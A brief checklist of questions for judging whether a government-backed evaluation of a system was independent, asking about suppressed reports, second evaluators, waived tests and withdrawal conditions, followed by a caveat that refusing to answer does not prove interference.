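- Has this evaluator ever published a serious failure of something its own government was promoting?
- If the result had been bad, would anyone outside have noticed that a report was missing?
- If a second evaluator agreed, did it have its own access to the system and a different boss?
- Did anyone waive a test, remove evidence or relabel the system so that the rules no longer applied?
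- When does the conclusion expire, and what would make the government withdraw the system?

A government may have good security reasons for not answering some of these questions, and a refusal doesn't prove that anyone interfered. But a reader who can't find out who controlled the report has no grounds for assuming that the suppression rate is zero.
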